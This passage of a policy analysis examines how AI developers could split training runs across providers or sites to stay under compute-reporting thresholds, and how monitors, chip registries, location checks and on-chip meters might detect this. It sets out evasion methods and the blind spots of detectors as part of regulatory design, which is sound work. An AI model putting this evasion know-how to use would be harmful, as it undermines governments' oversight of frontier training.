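The term "structuring" comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits, often at several banks. A bank adds up the deposits it can see and reports suspicious patterns to a financial intelligence unit, which can compare reports from different banks. Structuring is itself a crime in the United States, even if the money comes from a legal source. A compute law could copy that rule. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that a developer had divided its run to avoid reporting, not that the model was dangerous.

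Anti-money-laundering controls as a whole have a discouraging record. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze probably only about 0.2% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. That figure doesn't measure how often banks catch structured deposits, because it covers every kind of laundering and police may detect a crime without recovering the money. But it does show that a large reporting system can exist for decades and still leave most of the money untouched. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022.

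Compute should be easier to police than cash. At $2 per chip-hour, each stage in the five-provider example would cost about $56 million, and few new customers spend that much in six weeks and then leave. The run also takes most of a year, which gives investigators time to act. Egan and Heim point out that few organisations need compute on this scale, so a government team could investigate and spot-check them itself, which it could not do for millions of bank accounts. These advantages shrink as the floor falls towards 10^24 FLOP, because a stage of that size costs less than $1.5 million at the same price and looks like ordinary business.

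Banking also has institutions that compute monitoring lacks. Banks have a legal duty to identify their customers and a government office to report to, and regulators can fine banks that don't comply. Even so, Egan and Heim describe a culture of non-compliance in the early years of the US law, and they want regulators to impose substantial penalties on cloud providers from the start. They also suggest financially rewarding employees who report violations. Rewards could be particularly useful against sequential structuring, because the engineers who move the checkpoint from one provider to the next know the stages belong to the same run.

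## Detecting one run spread over several sites at once

A developer can divide a training run among several sites that work on it at the same time, instead of moving it from one provider to the next. This is parallel structuring if the aim is to keep every part below a reporting threshold. The sites must exchange updates throughout the run, and a monitor can look for these exchanges. But newer training methods have made them much smaller and less frequent.

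### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary multi-site training, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data. At every step, each site computes a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change and in which direction. The sites average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. No site can start the next step until it has the average.

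A gradient contains one number per parameter. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, each number takes up 2 bytes, and a step takes 10 seconds. Each site then has to send

70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 140 GB per step

140 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 112 Gbit/s

and receive about as much. Links between servers in modern data centres run at 400 Gbit/s or more, according to Rahman, but ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical upload speed at around 60 Mbit/s. At that speed, sending the gradient from one 10-second step would take more than five hours. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years.

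### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets the copies drift apart for a while before combining them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θ_i, from the old ones and sends the difference.
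4. The system averages the differences from all k sites: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θ_i).
5. A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site receives the new version.

Suppose one weight is 1.00 at the start of a cycle, and four sites finish with 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The average difference is 0.07, so plain averaging would give a new weight of 0.93. DiLoCo's second optimiser also uses momentum, which moves the weight further if recent cycles moved it in the same direction. Plain averaging performed poorly in tests by Douillard and colleagues.

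With H = 500, the 70-billion-parameter model needs an average of only

112 Gbit/s ÷ 500 ≈ 0.22 Gbit/s.

That average holds only if each site spreads its 140 GB over the 83 minutes between exchanges. In the original method, the sites send everything at once and wait for the result, so they need a faster link or must pause training. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times while training continues. Google's own figures show a saving of similar size. For a simulated run across eight data centres, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training and 0.84 Gbit/s for Google's newest method, a 236-fold reduction.

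Exchanging updates so rarely did surprisingly little harm to the model's performance. In the main test of the original method, eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500 and reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity 2.9% worse. But the 2023 tests used models with at most 400 million parameters, so they were weak evidence about frontier training.

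### What developers have trained this way

The first well-known large example was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes exchanging updates.

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is much larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that about 17 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, or about every 21 minutes, and each exchange took only 70 seconds. This was possible because they compressed the data by a factor of more than 146. From every 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, in a very coarse number format, and carried the rest over to the next round.

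The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on five of the other six tests. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, is designed to survive failures. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever arrives within a short window and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed more than once a minute. With eight sites, the system spent 88% of its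 time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips when some failed. The resulting models were about equally good.

In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The method also worked when a single run mixed two generations of Google chips, even though the slowest sites were 18% slower than the fastest.

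The table compares the main runs that have published token counts against the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Covenant-72B figure comes from Rahman, and the others use the 6ND formula.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
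| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion-parameter test | April 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 200 times as much to reach California's or New York's. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. If growth continued at that rate, a run of this kind would pass the EU's threshold around the start of 2028, but a forecast based on only two runs is unreliable.

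Developers have since gone beyond 72 billion parameters. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announced distributed training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale by June 2026, and the company 0G says its DiLoCoX framework had scaled to 107 billion a year earlier. More parameters don't necessarily mean more compute. A model that used all of its 100 billion parameters for every token would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, 15 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

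Large companies could go much further, because they can link big data centres instead of recruiting volunteers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical run whose model and data would imply roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Its example, as Rahman describes it, connects 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of fibre. Such sites would be easy to find from satellite images. According to Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, Google's method can supplement giant clusters, but the largest models still need purpose-built sites with very fast internal links.

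### One coordinator or none

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates sites that are far apart, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computing power without a central coordinator. Policy discussions often confuse the two, which use the same low-communication methods but create different problems for a regulator.

A company usually has an innocent reason for spreading training over several sites, since the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to get in one place. It is also a single developer with one set of legal duties. If it hides the run, monitors have to work out that the sites belong together, but they then know whom to order to stop.

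Decentralised training is easier to notice because the organisers have to recruit contributors. Anyone could follow the Covenant-72B run on a public blockchain, and Lidin and colleagues used that record to count at least 70 participants over the whole run. But a blockchain account isn't a verified identity, and no single company would have a duty to report a fully decentralised run's total compute.

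Nobody had built a fully decentralised system when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B was only partly decentralised. Anyone with the right hardware could join, but a validator chose which updates to use, participants exchanged them through Cloudflare's storage service, and the team changed the learning rate during the run. A government could have told the team to stop or told Cloudflare to close the accounts.

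Newer methods could remove some of these control points. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with approximate averaging, which copes better with delays and lost connections. It was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, in which participants coordinate directly and reorganise themselves after a failure, would have no obvious point of intervention. They also see benefits in decentralisation, such as using private data without giving it to a central company, and take no position on whether it is good overall.

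Even a distributed run with a single synchroniser is getting harder to stop by closing sites one at a time. In most of Google's tests, the synchroniser needed a contribution from only one site to continue, so closing half of the sites would slow the run without ending it. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites together. The synchroniser is a better target, because the sites can't combine their work without it. It also receives regular reports of how many steps and tokens each site has completed, which would be valuable evidence of the run's total compute. But it runs on ordinary processors, so a scheme that tracks only AI chips would miss it.

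### Can monitors recognise the traffic?

Seferis and Fist argue that parallel structuring is detectable because a normal training job shouldn't exchange data with the outside world, so a workload that looks like training but sends data elsewhere is suspicious. They expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals and remain large even after a thousandfold reduction. Their algorithm looks for a customer's workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D, with each other. It then adds those workloads together, as it does the stages of a sequential run.

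They suggest basing the traffic limit D on the model's size times the expected number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 60-day run has about 518,000 steps. Ordinary training would send about 73,000 TB from each site, so a thousandfold reduction gives a limit of 73 TB. DiLoCo with H = 500 would send about 145 TB, twice the limit, but compression like Covenant-72B's would bring the traffic well below it. Detecting the compressed run would require a much lower D, which would cause more false alarms from routine transfers between a customer's own systems.

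The claim that training jobs exchange no outside data is also too strong. Developers back up checkpoints to other sites, and models that learn to use online tools need internet access. Covenant-72B's participants downloaded fresh training data throughout the run.

Measuring traffic between pairs of workloads could miss a run. Covenant-72B's participants shared updates by uploading them to Cloudflare for the others to download, rather than sending them directly to one another. The organisers did this openly and for convenience, so a monitor should expect honest developers to do it too. A better test would be whether workloads regularly exchange data with the same storage service.

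In that arrangement, downloads are easier to notice than uploads. According to the published compression figures, each participant uploaded about 2 GB per round but had to download up to 19 updates of that size, or about 37 GB. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 Mbit/s, but downloading 37 GB at that speed would take about ten minutes, not the 70 seconds they report. The figures would be consistent if the limit were 500 megabytes per second. Anyone calibrating a detector on this run would need to resolve the discrepancy first, because it changes the expected peak traffic by a factor of eight.

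Kryś and colleagues doubt that the timing of network traffic is reliable evidence. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged no data for 38 minutes at a time, and a developer could vary the interval enough to hide any pattern. Google's system works differently, sending a fragment at every step. Rahman adds that most internet traffic is encrypted, so an outsider can analyse only its volume and route. He argues that distributed training could run over an ordinary household connection and that a developer could make the traffic irregular without slowing the training.

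These arguments partly concern different monitors. Rahman considers internet providers, which would have to pick out a training site among millions of broadband customers. Seferis and Fist consider cloud providers, which already know that a customer has rented a large cluster of AI chips and kept it busy for weeks. Traffic that is useless to an internet provider could give a cloud provider additional evidence. It would help most in a run split into several large stages, where each site already attracts attention and the monitor only has to determine whether the sites are training the same model. A developer with its own chips at many small sites would avoid cloud providers, so Rahman's pessimism is justified in that case.

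Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails when training needs almost no communication between sites. For example, a developer might train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end, though researchers have done this only at a small scale. Seferis and Fist were also reassured by the small size of the DiLoCo tests they knew of, which used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B has made that part of their argument outdated, although it used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

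### Rahman's simulation and its limits

Rahman simulated how far a determined developer could get with hardware spread over many small sites. He found that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site below every proposed registration limit. He adds that the extra cost makes this unattractive today, but that developers might pay it if regulation became a serious obstacle.

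The biggest uncertainty is whether the estimates of lost efficiency hold for much larger runs. Rahman based them on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The simulation extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B is a useful check because it performed better than some of his assumptions predicted, but a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 20 times as large, and one of 10^26 about 200 times. His conclusion is therefore much better supported near the EU's threshold than near the American ones, and he says the precise values are very uncertain above 10^26.

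The quality of the resulting models is also uncertain. Rahman estimates it using scaling laws from models trained with no more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and his estimate could be too high or too low. He also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good data and doesn't need to repeat any.

The simulation also allows about two years for a run. Rahman derives this from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

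T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending on AI. When they are high, a developer does better to start later with better technology. Today's rates give a run of about four and a half months. The two-year figure assumes that an international treaty has dramatically slowed AI progress. Rahman reports that a six-month run would still be enough to pass the thresholds, but a shorter run is more conspicuous because it needs more chips at once.

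He then rates six countermeasures, which the table lists from most to least promising. The ratings are his own judgements, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
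| Registration limits that count memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Most of the recommended measures become more effective as the number of sites grows. Hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair the hardware, and any of them could report the operation. Counting memory helps because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Rahman estimates that counting memory would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

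### Is AI compute just distributed computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, raises the more fundamental objection that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governments therefore can't govern it separately from other computing. Low-communication training seems to support his argument, since it runs over the same networks and storage services as other computing. A government that tried to find it by monitoring internet traffic would have to monitor everyone's traffic.

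The usual reply is that spreading a run out requires more chips. Low-communication methods don't reduce the compute a run needs, as Kryś and colleagues argue. In Rahman's model they increase it, because copies that train separately partly duplicate or undo one another's work. His largest simulated runs waste about 60% of their operations. The hardware for 10^25 FLOP of useful training costs about three times as much when the sites are linked by ordinary internet connections as it does in a single cluster. The wasted operations also count towards legal thresholds, which are based on the operations a developer performs rather than how much the model learns. A widely spread run would therefore cross a threshold with a weaker model than a run in one data centre.

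The reply is weaker when a run is split among a few large sites. With eight sites, Google's models were about as good as conventionally trained ones with the same compute, so a developer using a handful of data centres might need hardly any extra chips. It would still need as many specialised AI chips as a single-site run, housed in large buildings. Even Covenant-72B's volunteers each needed a server that cost about $50 an hour, according to Macrocosmos. Based on the chip speeds Rahman lists, each server was equivalent to about 18 H100s, slightly above the strictest proposed registration limit.

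Mueller's objection would become much stronger if ordinary computers could do the work. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a system from their company in which each machine trains only one block of the model and needs a few gigabytes of graphics memory. Their language model nearly matched the quality of a conventionally trained one, but it was tiny by current standards. In simulations of slow connections, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time.

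## Tracking chips and data centres instead of jobs

A developer can change its container, account or cloud provider, or spread a training run over sites that seldom communicate, but the run still needs chips and buildings with enough electricity to power them. An inspector who counts the chips or measures a building's power gets the same result regardless of the software or who has rented the machines.

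When a run moves from one provider to another, the chips stay where they are. The first provider rents its machines to someone else, and from outside both data centres look as busy as before. Tracking hardware can reveal how much compute exists and where, but linking the stages of a run also requires information about who used the chips and for what.

### Finding the buildings

The largest AI data centres are too big to hide. Epoch AI gave these estimates for the five largest in late November 2026. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

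| Site | Owner of the hardware | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Researchers find candidate sites through company announcements and news reports, then study satellite images and building permits, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). They often infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. If they know which chips are inside, they use a more reliable method and multiply the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. About 80% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, the range is roughly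 890 to 1,740 MW.

The public record of AI data centres has improved quickly. In late 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 sites with about a sixth of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, the record covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Power is a rough guide to compute unless the monitor knows the type of chip. Colossus 2 has almost 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has fewer than 500, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), presumably because its Ascend chips are less efficient. An inspector who applied Colossus 2's ratio to the Huawei site would overestimate the site's compute by a factor of two and a half.

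Smaller sites are much harder to find. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in three stages, each on 30,000 H100s at a different provider, so each cluster would draw only about 30 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can also draw a steady load of that size. Electricity companies could help narrow the search, but a government that wanted to hide a site could tell them not to.

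Satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), although infrared images can show the steady heat of a data centre in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching the records of companies that supply data centre equipment. It also recommends checking the design of data centres, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do for nuclear facilities. These checks could help to ensure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

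*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large clusters are available remotely through cloud services. An inspector who finds a site therefore still has to ask its owner for customer records.

### Registering clusters

A government could require owners to register their clusters, since owners know more about them than a satellite can show. The revoked US executive order set the threshold at roughly 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a far lower one, requiring owners to keep any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

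They chose 16 to fit their proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 and 20 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Each country would update its register every 90 days, listing the location, type, number and network connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips to another site. The notice period matters because sites grow quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW in November 2026 alone, although some of that may be a revision rather than new hardware.

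The low limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To find small clusters, a government would depend on sales records, informants and the owners' honesty.

The definition of a cluster also includes chips at different sites if the owner has networked them to work together. A group of cooperating sites would have to register even if each had fewer than 16 H100-equivalents. This closes a legal gap for runs that use low-communication training, but someone still has to discover that the sites are cooperating.

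With a limit of 16, the register would include all three clusters in the example but not the developer's name. A government could fix this by making owners list their large tenants and the dates of each rental. The register would then show the developer at all three sites, one after another.

### Counting memory as well as speed

Most proposed cluster rules have counted only computing speed, so they miss slow clusters with enough memory to hold a large model. A cluster of older A100s just below 16 H100-equivalents can have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that adding a memory limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train, from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

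He therefore proposed that owners register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, even if it is slow. Scher and colleagues' draft now includes this threshold alongside the one for speed.

Rahman expects the burden to be small, because the memory limit would usually affect only clusters of 17 or more specialised chips. But 17 A100s have only about five H100-equivalents of computing power, so a university group with a modest older cluster might have to register. Smaller clusters would reach the limit if they used newer chips with more memory. Nine Nvidia GH200s, with 144 GB each, would be enough. Regulators would probably have to raise the limit as memory per chip grows, or it would cover many machines that nobody is worried about.

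### Keeping a register of chips

A chip registry tracks individual chips from the factory to their destruction. It is practical because few factories make advanced chips. According to a count cited by Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner couldn't declare a chip broken and keep using it.

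Rahman thinks a chip registry would be especially effective against runs spread over many small sites. But he warns that developers can mix chip types within a run, so they could supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

A registry depends on owners filing accurate reports, and smugglers don't file any. Ansari describes research that used customs data to identify countries through which restricted chips pass. Informants could also help, and the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip export violations.

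### Locating a chip by signal delay

An owner could register a chip at one address and ship it to another. Location verification is meant to catch this, using a timed exchange of messages:

1. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
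4. The server calculates the greatest distance that a signal could have covered in that time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, then

distance ≤ (200 km/ms × 10 ms) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip may be much closer than that, because the chip and the network equipment take time to respond and cables rarely run straight. If those delays took up 4 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look closer by sending the signal faster than light. (Radio signals travel about 50% faster through air than light does through fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.)

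Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on geography. Knowing that a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark in Singapore rules out mainland China. The same distance from Taipei doesn't, because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km away. To rule out the mainland from there, the reply would have to arrive in well under two milliseconds. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

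Researchers tested both the method and a variation in 2026. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* measured delays to a cloud machine and checked them against its true location and 11 false ones. The test accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones, but it could not rule out the other two.

*5G CATS* (2026) describes a system that checks chips' locations over a mobile network. The verifier has to accept the slowest replies from correctly located chips, and each extra millisecond it allows lets a smuggler relay replies over about 100 km more fibre. In simulation, the system reduced the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds and rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. Correctly located chips would still fail occasionally, so the design suspends a chip until its next successful check instead of permanently erasing its key.

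Running several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate Ansari cites. The weak point is the chip's key, because a smuggler who extracted it could answer the servers from a different machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering.

Location also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Virginia could be training a model for a developer on another continent. In the three-provider example, all 90,000 chips would pass every location check, because none of them moved.

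### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want location checks mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). If it became law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. In mid-November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

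Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic audits as the mechanism instead of a timed signal. Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require the audits to be random or at short notice, so owners could remove evidence before the auditors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking, though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could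 indicate which country a chip is in.

Foster has an obvious interest in the bill, but Nvidia's software and the 2026 tests support his view that basic location checks are feasible. The software and tests are weaker evidence that the checks would work against an owner who tampers with the chips.

Even if it passes, the Act will do little to monitor frontier training. It covers chips that go abroad, while most of the large sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

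### Counting operations on the chip

A meter on the chip would measure training compute directly, without relying on a provider's bill or an assumed utilisation rate. Ansari compares three designs:

- The cheapest adapts the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. He considers it the weakest against dishonest owners, because they can reach the counters through the chip's firmware.
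- Another puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.
- FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all the data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

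Metering could detect a run that moves in stages, but only if a regulator can combine the counts. In the three-provider example, each chip at the first provider performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, far too few to matter alone. Each chip's signed report would need to identify the chip, the period, the training run and the checkpoint from which the stage began. Without the checkpoint, the developer could present each stage as a new run. Chips could link the stages by logging the model's weights.

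The regulator must also avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose each provider's final report gives the model's running total. The three reports would show 8 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding them gives 4.3 × 10^26, more than double the true figure. The regulator should add only the new operations in each stage:

8 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same problem arises if a developer trains two versions of a model from one checkpoint and later merges them, because each version's compute total includes the compute used to train the checkpoint. FlexHEG devices are designed to prevent this double counting, but Ansari found that nobody had manufactured one.

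### Licences and connection limits

A time-limited licence lets a chip run at full speed only until a set date or until it has performed a set number of operations. In a scheme described by RAND, a US research organisation, a GPU whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, so part of the technology exists.

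Licensing would also create records. If each licence covered 10^21 operations, an H100 running at half speed would need a new one about every 23 days. The licensing authority would receive requests for all 90,000 chips in the example, whichever provider owned them. But the requests would come from the providers, so the authority could link the three stages only if each request named the customer and the training run.

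Connection limits are meant to stop owners from combining small groups of chips into a large training cluster. Under these limits, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other approved chips. One proposal would limit all other connections to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

A fixed set with a limit of one gigabyte per second wouldn't block the communication that low-communication training needs, although Rahman writes that a fixed set would block it directly. One gigabyte per second is 8 Gbit/s, about 36 times the average of 0.22 Gbit/s that DiLoCo needs for a 70-billion-parameter model. A limit low enough to block this training would probably also interfere with ordinary work such as loading data. Connection limits also wouldn't catch sequential structuring, because each stage can run within an approved group.

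### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. The table gives his ratings for the measures discussed here and adds whether each would catch a run that moves between providers.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Would it catch a run that moves in stages? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring power use | Deployable for finding large sites | No |
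| Physical inspection | Deployable | Only if inspectors compare customer records or checkpoints from each site |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Only if it also lists who rents the chips |
| Location verification | Near-term in software, requires R&D for strong tamper resistance | No |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Yes, if reports cover every chip and identify the run |
| Hardware-enforced licences | Requires R&D | Yes, if requests name the customer and the run |
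| On-chip connection limits | Speculative | No |

The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and chip makers may have made more progress in private. Still, the two hardware measures that could automatically add up the compute used in a divided run are among those that need years of work.

Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them about 4 years after that. If development had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year or so after the estimate.

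Delay is risky because governments can require new features most easily while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari expects that advantage to last until about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and 2036 in his optimistic one.

### Chips already in use

The biggest gap is the hardware already sold, which totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Rahman notes that owners can't add licences or connection limits to a chip unless it already has suitable firmware, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

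Scher and colleagues estimate that chips typically stay useful for a few years, which may be an underestimate. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and in Rahman's 2026 simulation it is still often the best choice for distributed training. If chips remain useful for six years, one sold without a meter in 2029 could still be training models in 2035. By then the old chips would make up a much smaller share of the world's compute, but they would be as fast as before and could still reach a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP.

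The gap is smaller for location checks, because H100s already contain secure hardware that could support these checks with new software. Scher and colleagues are also optimistic that engineers could retrofit other mechanisms within one to two years if the chips were already being tracked. That is a good reason to start a chip registry early, although a registry alone won't catch staged runs.

### Security, privacy and sovereignty

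Critics of hardware controls point out that owners have the chips in their own buildings and can take their time attacking them. Ansari replies that the danger depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid reporting would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and similar protections can address. A well-funded group might extract a chip's secrets by measuring its power use. A government could alter the circuits of individual chips, but altering thousands would be prohibitively expensive.

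He therefore argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This is persuasive for attacks on finished chips, but less reassuring if a government interferes with the design or the factory, because one hidden flaw could then affect a whole production run.

Privacy is a concern because a registry could show competitors which companies are expanding, and meters could show how much they train. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers a good way to keep a chip's exact location private. The chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and prove only that it is in a permitted area. Confidential computing might protect a run's total compute in the same way, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that the GPU versions did not yet support workloads on more than one chip.

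The sovereignty objection is the hardest to answer. A country that imports licensed chips would depend on whoever issues the licences, probably the United States at present. The IAEA has no comparable power, since it can't switch off a country's reactors remotely. One proposal would require several governments to agree before anyone withholds a licence, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

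A monitoring scheme could avoid much of the objection by leaving out licences, since registries, location checks and meters don't need an off-switch. It would lose a means of enforcement but might keep track of more chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's chip development. Fear of a remote shutdown could plausibly have the same effect.

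## Checking the record of how a model was trained

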